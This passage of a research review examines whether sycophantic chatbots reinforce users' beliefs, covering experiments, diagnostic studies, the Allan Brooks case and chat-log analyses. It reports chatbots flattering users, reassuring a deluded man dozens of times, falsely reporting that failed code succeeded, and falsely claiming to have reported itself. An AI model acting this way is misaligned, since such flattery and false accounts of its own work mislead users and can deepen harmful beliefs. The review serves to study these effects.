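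Users may also discount agreement they have learned to expect, much like the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. But frequency of use was not assigned, so these people may differ from occasional users in other ways.

People became more confident even as they moved away from their first leanings. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the added confidence was justified. Researchers who measured only confidence would have seen the same rise expected from a feedback loop and could have mistaken the effect of good advice for a harmful loop.

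This is the best evidence so far against the idea that ordinary sycophancy usually makes people more extreme. But participants had first seen each problem only minutes earlier and had little reason to defend the answer they leaned toward. The shop owner, by contrast, has spent an afternoon on her database, and a chatbot may not be able to see the facts on her server that would change her mind.

### Why people return to agreeable systems

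A biased answer matters more if it brings the user back for another. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people rated agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. When Cheng and colleagues compared ratings of an AI system, people also trusted the agreeing version 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Most of these people said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

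People can also mistake agreement for impartiality. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described an AI that had merely endorsed their view as "objective" or "fair", and that replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A user who makes this mistake behaves like the naive user in the formal models, and may also dismiss a system that could have corrected them.

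A satisfying conversation with an AI may leave people with less reason to ask anyone else. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. The sycophantic AI group felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). In the formal models, even a little outside evidence can stop a spiral, so losing such conversations could matter more than one would expect from the small effect sizes.

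People seem to like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic chatbot scored lower than their ordinary one for usefulness and enjoyment, and slightly fewer people wanted to use it again. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy reduced trust in a chatbot that was already friendly, because it made the chatbot seem less authentic. The studies that found a clear preference for agreement also used mostly personal or political conversations, where being understood is part of what people want. Conlon and Schwardmann used many tasks in which people were paid for good decisions, which gave them a reason to prefer useful advice.

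Companies do not seem to be competing to make their models more agreeable, either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot.

### Three weeks of conversations

An experiment with a single session can't show whether the effects add up over repeated conversations. Certainty could rise by four points each time, for a total of 40 points after ten conversations. The first increase might instead fade by the next morning, or users might learn to discount the praise. Slightly surer users might also ask more slanted questions, which would make the effects of later conversations larger.

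Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest experiment on this so far, with 1,364 people, between January and April 2026. For three weeks, most participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o four times a week, and the rest had no AI conversations. The conversations were about personal situations in which someone had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical support could do harm in such situations.

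Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People who talked to the sycophantic AI were no more certain than those who talked to the neutral one, but they were more certain than those who talked to the challenging one. This again suggests that researchers who don't include a neutral condition can mistake an effect of disagreement for an effect of agreement. Intellectual humility did not change detectably. People with the sycophantic AI also rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did, so the boost to self-image that Rathje and colleagues had found did not appear.

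Participants increasingly felt that the AI understood them. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). However, they did not spend less time with other people, so they still had their usual sources of disagreement.

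The feedback loop had little chance to build in this experiment. The agreeable chatbot kept no memory between sessions, and participants picked a topic each time from a list of 16. Someone could discuss a friendship on Monday and their sleep on Wednesday, leaving the AI no single belief to reinforce over the three weeks. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a person returns every evening to one theory with a chatbot that remembers the previous night.

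Participants also rated their certainty after every session, which can change people's judgements. *Rating our certainty* reports that asking people to rate their confidence after each judgement made their subjective attitudes more extreme and their factual judgements less extreme. All the AI groups answered the same questions, so the comparison between them is fair, but the ratings make the flat trend over time harder to interpret.

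Unlike ordinary users, the participants were also paid. About 84% of people in the AI groups completed all 12 sessions, which earned them a bonus whether or not they liked their chatbot. Outside an experiment, someone who found the challenging version tiresome could have stopped using it.

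## Experiments on the range of alternatives people consider

To find out how many explanations someone has in mind, researchers have to record the explanations or solutions the person comes up with, then count them and assess how much they differ. A confidence rating doesn't measure this. Design researchers have long used sketches in this way to study fixation, the tendency of designers to stay close to a first or example solution.

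### Fixation on an example

In the classic test, Jansson and Smith gave two groups the same design problem and showed one of them an example solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, so counting them would have shown little difference, but the group that saw the example produced designs more like it.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) adapted this test to an image generator. Sixty people with some design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. A third worked unaided, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use the 2023 version of the image generator Midjourney. The fixation score was the share of the 14 features that reappeared in a sketch.

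The published estimates work out to a fixation score of about 24% for a typical unaided sketch, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. So both tools increased fixation, Midjourney only slightly more than image search. The evidence that they reduced variety was weaker. Raters sorted all the sketches into 83 groups of similar ones and counted how many groups each person's work covered. Midjourney probably reduced this number (estimated probability 86%), but image search seemed to reduce it at least as much.

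The prompts suggest how a narrow starting point can carry through to the result. About two-thirds of them used words from the instructions or terms related to robots, and 44% of the resulting images were humanoid robots similar to the example. The more of the example's features an image set contained, the more the next sketch tended to contain (a correlation of 0.56). A feedback loop could explain this correlation, but so could people already thinking of robots, who would both ask for robots and draw them whatever the images looked like.

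Some participants moved away from the example but became fixated on the generator's images instead. One typed "goddess" and then drew several similar women's faces that closely resembled the generated images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. The standard score does not detect it because a woman's face shares few features with the example robot.

### Variety within one person and across people

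Most studies of how language models affect people's ideas measure how much ideas differ between people, not how many one person considers. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten shop owners with slow websites each suspect a different cause, and a chatbot gives all of them the same list of five. Each owner now considers more causes, but the group considers fewer. A belief feedback loop would instead narrow each owner to their own suspicion and leave the group as varied as before. So a loss of variety across people is not evidence of the loop.

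*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors in English. When an AI suggested the metaphors, they were more alike than when people worked alone. When people thought of their own metaphors and the AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, but the explanations drifted towards a common style.

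*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 486 people had to find new uses for car parts such as sensors and steering wheels. In one condition, participants wrote an idea of at most ten words and GPT-4.1 developed it. In another, the model offered analogies from other fields and then asked questions while the participant developed the idea. Ideas varied much more across people in the second condition than in the first (by 0.76 standard deviations), but free chat with the model produced just as much variety as the second condition. When the model instead suggested improvements to the participant's idea, ideas varied less than in free chat, although the researchers had expected them to vary more.

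Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of variety. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each. They then assigned each idea to three of 28 categories, one for the area of fitness, one for the psychological need it met and one for the form of the product.

Within a single list, people and the model were equally fixated, with each further idea adding about one new category for both. They differed mainly in their first ideas. Those of ten people together covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Since one idea alone covers three categories, the newer model was proposing almost the same product each time.

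Telling GPT-4o to answer as a different ordinary person in each session made its first ideas as varied as the human group's, but the ideas within each session stayed closer to the opening theme. A stored user profile could similarly give each user a different starting point and then keep the answers near it, though Deng and colleagues did not test this. The model fixated less when it was told to draft short titles, make them more different from one another, and then write out the ideas. Combining the two methods produced more varied ideas than the human group did.

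They also found that comparing numerical representations of texts' meaning, the usual way to measure variety, made the gap between people and GPT-4o look two to three times as large as their categories did. The measure is partly sensitive to wording, and a model words different ideas in similar ways. Both the metaphor and the car-part experiments used this measure, so some of the sameness in their results may come from the AI's prose style, especially where the model wrote out the final ideas.

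### Novices with a sycophantic chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to a person's own explanations over several exchanges. The study had 24 undergraduates, who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts, repair two faulty machine-learning programs. One predicted people's income and the other predicted the quality of wine. Each contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data or measurements on very different scales.

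Each student repaired two programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one. They first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then rated 12 statements about the program from certainly false to certainly true. After 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot, they rated the statements again. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which was given the planted errors, detected misconceptions in the student's messages and passed them to the chatbot. The highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the student anyway.

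With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between students in both conditions.

Students' initially wrong beliefs moved towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot but did not change detectably with the sycophantic one. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. Their figures fit a milder claim, that the misconceptions survived because nothing challenged them. The number of correct beliefs did not differ detectably between the chatbots, so the choice of chatbot mainly affected how strongly students held their beliefs.

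The students asked both chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates, but they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic one, compared with 3% for the less sycophantic one. Part of this gap follows from how the researchers defined over-reliance. They counted a stretch of work as over-reliance when a student asked a mistaken question, received a confirming answer and acted on it, and the less sycophantic chatbot seldom gave such answers.

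Students agreed more strongly that the less sycophantic chatbot had helped them consider alternatives. This self-report was the only measure of the range of ideas, and nobody counted the explanations students had in mind before and after using the chatbot.

Most students did not notice the sycophancy. Half saw no difference between the chatbots, five noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and seven described a difference in how much the chatbots agreed or offered alternatives. One of the seven said of the sycophantic version, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any." Others blamed their own questions for the difference. Correcting students did not always work either. One student was sure that a model with only six input features could not be overfitting, which means learning the training data too closely to work well on new data. When the chatbot correctly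 said that the model was overfitting, the student rated the chatbot as unreliable.

The experiment encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses. In pilot sessions, when people just asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved similarly because users had stated no belief for them to agree or disagree with. The less sycophantic chatbot also received hints from a model that knew the answers, so an ordinary chatbot would probably correct fewer mistakes. The experiment had no group that worked alone, so it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot left students worse off than having no help.

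### Programmers who kept adjusting a failed fix

A person can also get stuck when every attempt is independently tested. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025), 25 programmers worked on nine faulty programs for up to two hours. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 had no AI. All of them used a program prover, which checks mathematically whether code does what its specification requires.

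The recordings show several programmers in what the researchers call a hallucination loop. The model proposed a plausible but wrong fix, the prover rejected it, and the programmer tried to repair the fix, often several times, without understanding why it failed. Some submitted small variations of the model's code without clear reasoning. Others, whom the researchers call "prejudiced", built their prompts around an existing hypothesis, such as that the specification must be wrong, and misled the model. These programmers hardly ever solved a task directly. Programmers mostly kept to one way of working, although some gave up.

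The prover's rejections were real evidence, like Wason telling a student that a rule was wrong. But a failed proof refutes only the fix, so the programmer can keep believing the diagnosis that led to it, just as the shop owner could move from one slow query to the next.

The group without AI solved more tasks overall, but the sample was so small that Huang and colleagues avoid detailed statistics. GPT-4o mini was also far weaker than today's coding models. In most of the loops, the programmers fixated on a wrong idea that came from the model. Only the "prejudiced" programmers started with a belief of their own, as in a belief feedback loop.

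### Lists of possible diagnoses

Clinicians already record the alternatives they consider in a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, had 20 clinicians write such lists for 302 difficult published cases, first unaided and then with either search engines and medical references or those tools plus a language model trained on medical data.

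Specialists judged clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses to be more comprehensive when they were written with the AI. The correct diagnosis appeared in 51.7% of these lists, compared with 44.4% of lists written after a search and 36.1% of lists written without help. The interface suggested that clinicians first ask for the ten most likely diagnoses, a request that doesn't mention what they suspect. Clinicians asked roughly three questions per case, so most of them had little chance to steer the model towards their own ideas.

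An AI system may suggest different diagnoses if a clinician states a suspicion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case independently. Some clinicians saw its analysis before giving their own, and others entered theirs first. In a sample of 58 cases examined after the trial, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it went second, so its second opinion was evidently not independent.

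Yet the clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without it. Nearly all of them said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list. That confidence was often justified, but agreement from an AI that has already read the list is weak evidence that the list is right.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models in simulations where a clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one. Although told to do their own analysis, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they saw the case alone. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for the best version of Gemini 3 Pro. A list that contained the correct diagnosis raised the rate by 20.4 points, partly because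 the models could copy from it. Lopez and colleagues also told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, and accuracy recovered in all three.

This is the closest evidence that a user's narrow framing can remove the right explanation from an AI system's answer. But no clinician read these answers, so it doesn't show that anyone considered fewer explanations as a result.

### Other causes of narrowing

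Anchoring, the influence of whatever information comes first, can narrow thinking after a single answer. A Japanese trial, described in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave physicians two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses. Half of them also saw ten diagnoses that an AI had produced without knowing what the physician thought. According to *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, both groups filled about 92% of the spaces, but the physicians who had seen the AI's list wrote more diagnoses that matched it. Their answers moved towards the AI's without any feedback loop. Because physicians could write only three diagnoses per case, the trial could hardly have detected a wider range. Anchoring isn't inevitable, since *DiagLink* (2026) reports no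 noticeable effect from a system that showed physicians the patient's history and its reasoning along with its diagnoses.

People may also stop looking for alternatives to save effort. *Partnering with Generative AI* calls this algorithmic loafing, in which people do less themselves and accept the model's output with little reflection. Some of the sketchers copied words from the instructions into Midjourney because they felt stuck. If effort is the obstacle, a system could help by making alternatives easier to find. In *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue*, Cao, Shigyo and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that follows each answer with four questions based on Aristotle's four causes: what a thing is made of, what form it takes, what brings it about and what it is for. In a study of 36 learners, it encouraged them to consider more perspectives than an ordinary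 version did.

A third possibility is that the model itself offers little variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that language models keep producing familiar solutions, and that prompts asking for wild or absurd ideas help only partly. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o's product ideas became more varied when it had to find new solutions to problems that students had chosen. Some of the sameness therefore comes from how the model frames the task.

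These causes predict different results for two people who start with different suspicions:

| Cause of narrowing | Depends on the user's stated view? | What the two people end up considering |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the first answer | No | Mainly what the system mentioned first |
| Saving effort | No | Whatever came easily, with little added later |
| Sameness in the model's output | No | Much the same short list |
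| Belief feedback loop | Yes | Each mainly their own suspicion, with fewer rivals after each round |

To isolate the feedback loop, an experiment therefore needs several rounds of questions, a system whose answers depend on the user's stated view, and a comparison system that is the same except that it isn't given that view. Anchoring, effort and the model's habits would affect both groups, so a difference between them would point to the loop. The experiment also has to record the alternatives people consider. Bo and colleagues used several rounds and answers that depended on the user's view, but did not count explanations. Batista and Griffiths recorded only one guess per round in their number task. McDuff and colleagues recorded whole lists, but began with a neutral question.

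For the slow website, researchers could give each participant a randomly chosen early clue to prompt their first suspicion. Participants would list every cause they thought worth checking, with no limit, before their first question and after their last. One chatbot would receive their questions as written, and a second would receive them after a separate model had removed any sign of what the participant suspected. A third could limit its answers to a randomly chosen cause, to test whether one-sided answers narrow the list even when they don't match the participant's own suspicion. Asking for the full list after every round would show when each alternative dropped out, but it would also keep reminding participants that alternatives exist, so only some of them should do it.

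## Records of real conversations

Researchers can't ethically induce delusions, so they study the extreme form of this feedback loop through saved conversations. One of the best-documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints a New York Times analysis of the transcript, and Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, gives dates for the main events.

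### Allan Brooks's discovery

On 6 May, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript, saw this as the turning point and described the earlier answers as "pretty straightforward and accurate". Within 36 messages of his first question, ChatGPT told Brooks he had "pierced the veil".

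Around midnight, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. "Not even remotely crazy", it replied, and when he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it said that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. On 13 May, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in "some role-playing loop" and whether the theory existed only inside their conversation. This was close to the truth, but ChatGPT answered that he was "deep in the woods of something real".

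After a week, Brooks had roughly the right explanation in mind. Unlike someone with tunnel vision, he was still considering alternatives. But he kept asking a source that would reassure him whether or not the theory was sound, so he couldn't use its answers to judge the theory.

His other tests had the same defect. ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to break encryption with the new theory, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no training in programming and couldn't tell that the reports were false. On 15 May, believing that he could now break the codes that protect banks, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptography experts. Almost nobody replied, as one would expect if the theory was nonsense, but ChatGPT told him that people weren't answering because his findings were so serious. When his brother said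 he seemed to have delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT argued that he didn't. Several of his friends were no help either, since they found the discovery exciting.

Brooks consulted a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, using prompts he later recognised as leading. Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein, which could be said of any sufficiently ambitious theory, whether or not it is true.

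By 24 May, Brooks believed that he had decoded a message from aliens, and was troubled that even junior researchers ignored his emails about it. He opened a new chat with Gemini, described his work with ChatGPT as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%" and suggested that the other AI was mirroring its user's excitement. For half an hour, Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false.

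Switching to another chatbot would probably not have been enough. New York Times reporters gave Claude and Gemini excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from different points in Brooks's conversation and had them write the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's first answer to Brooks suggests that moving to a different conversation was not enough either if he still asked a leading question. On 24 May, he used a different conversation and asked a question that leaned the other way. Chatbots readily supply objections on request, but this time the reply included a rival explanation that he could test against ChatGPT's answers.

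### What one case can show

Brooks's case shows that such a spiral is possible and in what order the events happened. It also shows that even dozens of reality checks may not protect a person who asks the wrong source. It can't show how often such spirals happen. The public knows about this one because Brooks recovered, posted his story online and gave reporters his transcript.

The case also cannot show what Brooks would have believed without the chatbot. He regularly used cannabis and smoked more as his stress grew. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered the cannabis significant. Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his own therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

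Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's safety tools on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. By Milton's account, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of those messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. These figures don't measure how the answers affected him. ChatGPT's statement that the conversation "became a feedback loop" is poor evidence, because Brooks was by then accusing it of deceiving him and it was agreeing with him again. It also said that it had reported itself to OpenAI, which it had no way to do.

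Other people's accounts often include a similar outside intervention. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a man called James, who was trying to rescue what he took to be a conscious chatbot until he read about Brooks and recognised himself. Milton interviewed Joe Alary, who believed he was building a revolutionary AI companion until programmers he had hired found that his files held only meaningless code. These accounts fit the formal models, in which a little independent evidence can stop a spiral. But they come only from people who got out, so they may overstate how often such evidence works.

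*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes a single case, in which one of the two researchers wrote an elaborate set of prompts to help manage their own thinking and moods. Within 48 hours of finishing the prompts, this person was handing decisions to the model and using its text to answer critics. The person has bipolar disorder, and Cheng and Song can't rule out a hypomanic episode as a cause. But the behaviour stopped when someone interrupted the conversation, and a redesigned system used in the same period caused no relapse. The paper doesn't claim that other people would follow the same 48-hour course.

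### Nineteen logs, message by message

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looks for this feedback loop in the chat logs of 19 people, which contain 390,447 messages. Many of the logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Brooks helps to run the group, so the sample may include his case. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient. By this measure, 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

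The researchers then estimated how each such message changed the odds that later messages would also endorse a delusion. They distinguished four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker to their own later messages. In their model, every delusional message influences the later messages of both speakers. Its influence on each speaker fades by a fixed proportion every time that speaker takes a turn, and the half-life is the number of turns it takes to fall by half. If another delusional message arrives before the influence of the first has faded, the two effects add up.

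| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Odds in the first message affected | Odds in the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published estimates and do not appear in the paper. They are easier to interpret than the strengths because the model applies one turn's decay before a push reaches its first message, which reduces the user's push from 5.68 to about 1.25 on the model's scale.

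For a typical participant with no recent delusional messages, a delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot will endorse a delusion in its next reply from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user will do so in their next message from about 5% to 8%.

Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's influence on users as longer-lasting than the users' influence on it, but both fade quickly. A single chatbot message loses half its effect within one turn, and by the time its effect exceeds that of a user's message, both have almost disappeared.

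Repetition has a larger effect. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply for a long stretch, its combined effect on the user would level off at about 2.5 times the baseline odds, and its effect on its own next reply would level off at more than 50 times. In the logs, too, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences on average. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. This would explain why Claude and Gemini continued Brooks's conversation as ChatGPT had. Their input included ChatGPT's earlier replies, and they stayed consistent with those.

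But the same statistics could arise simply because the speakers stay on one topic. If two speakers discuss a sentient chatbot for 30 messages, each speaker's messages will predict that speaker's next one, whatever is influencing them. The labelling may strengthen this pattern, since the model that labelled each message also saw the three before it. It may therefore have been more likely to label an ambiguous message as delusional if it followed a delusional one.

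About a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters, and the labels missed a fifth of the messages that were. The labels also record what people wrote, not how strongly they believed it. The model resets every influence to zero at the start of each conversation and gives each person a fixed baseline, so it can't represent a conviction that grows over three weeks.

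In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a companion study of the same people, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. They excluded logs without evidence of delusions and had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so we can't tell from this figure whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual, or whether sycophancy separates people who spiral from those who don't.

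### Whether the delusions would have developed anyway

The main rival view is that chatbots shape the content of delusions without causing them. People have long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Machines and wires supplied the content of these delusions, but nobody would say they caused the illness. On this view, someone who was going to become delusional in 2025 anyway would naturally have delusions about a chatbot, and the chatbot would only echo them.

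Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots only echo their users by removing the path from chatbot to user in their model. If so, the chatbot's replies should not improve a prediction of the user's next message based on the user's earlier ones. Removing the path made the model fit significantly worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three parameters). With about 180,000 user messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the result shows that the replies carry some information about what users write next, but not that their influence is large.

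A subtler version of the rival view is still possible, because a chatbot's reply can predict a user's next message without causing it. For example, a user's conviction might grow during a sleepless night and first show in a message that isn't explicit enough to be labeled. The chatbot picks up on the conviction and endorses it, and the user's next message is explicit enough to get a label. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes could mislead their method, and describe their results as consistent with the feedback account that Dohnány and colleagues proposed.

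The history of technology doesn't settle the question either, because ChatGPT gave Brooks a new reason to believe each time he doubted. An imaginary wire can't answer, and a television shows the same thing to everyone.

The way Brooks's belief ended also counts against the idea that it would have developed the same way without ChatGPT. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". With ChatGPT's help, Brooks had explained away his brother's warning and the experts' silence. But he gave up the belief the same day he saw ChatGPT fail to answer Gemini's objections. It looks more like a false belief that depended on constant support than a fixed delusion. Brooks may not be typical of the support group, though, since other members had psychotic breaks or stays in psychiatric wards.

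Even if chatbots contribute to the harm, a less agreeable one might not have prevented it, since contradicting people with delusions often fails. Besides causing delusions or colouring them, chatbots might make an existing tendency worse. Mehta and colleagues suggest that steady reinforcement could make people more preoccupied with a belief and more convinced of it, turning an odd idea into a clinical problem. Their labels don't measure preoccupation or conviction, so this remains a hypothesis.

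Companies could get better evidence without putting anyone at additional risk. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The company could compare similar conversations from just before, during and after the update to check whether users' beliefs escalated more when the answers were more flattering. Brooks's conversation began about a week after OpenAI announced the withdrawal, so that update can't fully explain the flattery he received.

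### How people settle into ways of asking

Most people never come near such a spiral, but the ways they ask for things could still become less varied. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 people who used ChatGPT through a public website in 2023 and 2024. They took the first message of each session and separated the task from the wording around it. In "Could you please write me a poem about spring?", the poem is the task and "Could you please" is part of the wording.

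People settled on their wording within a handful of sessions, then reused a small set of phrases for a much wider range of tasks. A phrase someone used early on was 5 to 50 times more likely to come up again later. People who varied their wording more at the start also kept using the site for longer, though the data can't show why. People began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the habits were not permanent.

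This finding shows how people word their requests but not what they believe, since someone can begin every request in the same way and still ask about five possible causes of a slow website. The data also leave out the messages that matter most to the feedback loop. They include only requests to carry out a task, not questions of fact, and only the first message of each session, before any answer could influence the next question. Still, if people form habits this quickly, the shop owner might get used to naming a suspected cause in her first message and do it with every later fault, though Zhu and colleagues did not test for that kind of habit.

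### The wider loop through retraining

Qiu and colleagues describe a slower loop that runs through many users at once. Developers train models partly on what people write, people pick up views from the models, and the next models learn those views again. The lock-in hypothesis is that this cycle will eventually leave a whole population with false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

In a language-model simulation, 100 simulated people held views on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit the young. In one run, they began in two opposing camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held the same extreme view. Some convergence was almost guaranteed, because the AI authority only summarised their own views and nobody received new outside evidence. It is less obvious why views on all four topics ended near an extreme instead of in the middle.

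The usage data came from the website Zhu and colleagues studied and covered about 838,000 conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues had a language model extract the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, so the overall trend is unclear.

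The pattern was more consistent at the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of one of the models. The trend in diversity bent downwards each time. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users individually, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

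Three dates is a small sample, and something else could have changed at the same time, such as the kinds of tasks people brought to the website. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. Even if retraining caused the drops, this loop would differ from the shop owner's, because lock-in makes people more alike. The study also measured what people wrote about, and someone who mentions fewer political ideas to a chatbot may still hold or consider as many.

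### Rates in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), is the largest source of estimates of how often chatbots reinforce distorted beliefs. They had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One scale measured how far a conversation could distort the user's view of reality. A conversation counted as mild if Claude let a small factual error pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusional belief or made up information.

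About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential for distortion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. In 0.048% of conversations, or one in 2,100, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator because of it. Most of these users expressed no regret. This figure includes conversations with only moderate potential for distortion, so it does not mean that most severe conversations did harm. It is probably an underestimate, because people often act on a belief without telling the chatbot.

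These rates are shares of conversations, not of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week, one of them severe, adds one severe conversation and nine others to the data. The share of users affected in a week could therefore be several times higher than 0.076% if the severe conversations are spread across many people, or lower if a few people account for most of them. Because severe conversations are so rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations rated severe.

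Anthropic was also studying its own product. Steven Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. Some of these findings do not reflect well on Anthropic. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. Among conversations that users sent feedback on, these also seemed to become more common during 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who sent feedback.

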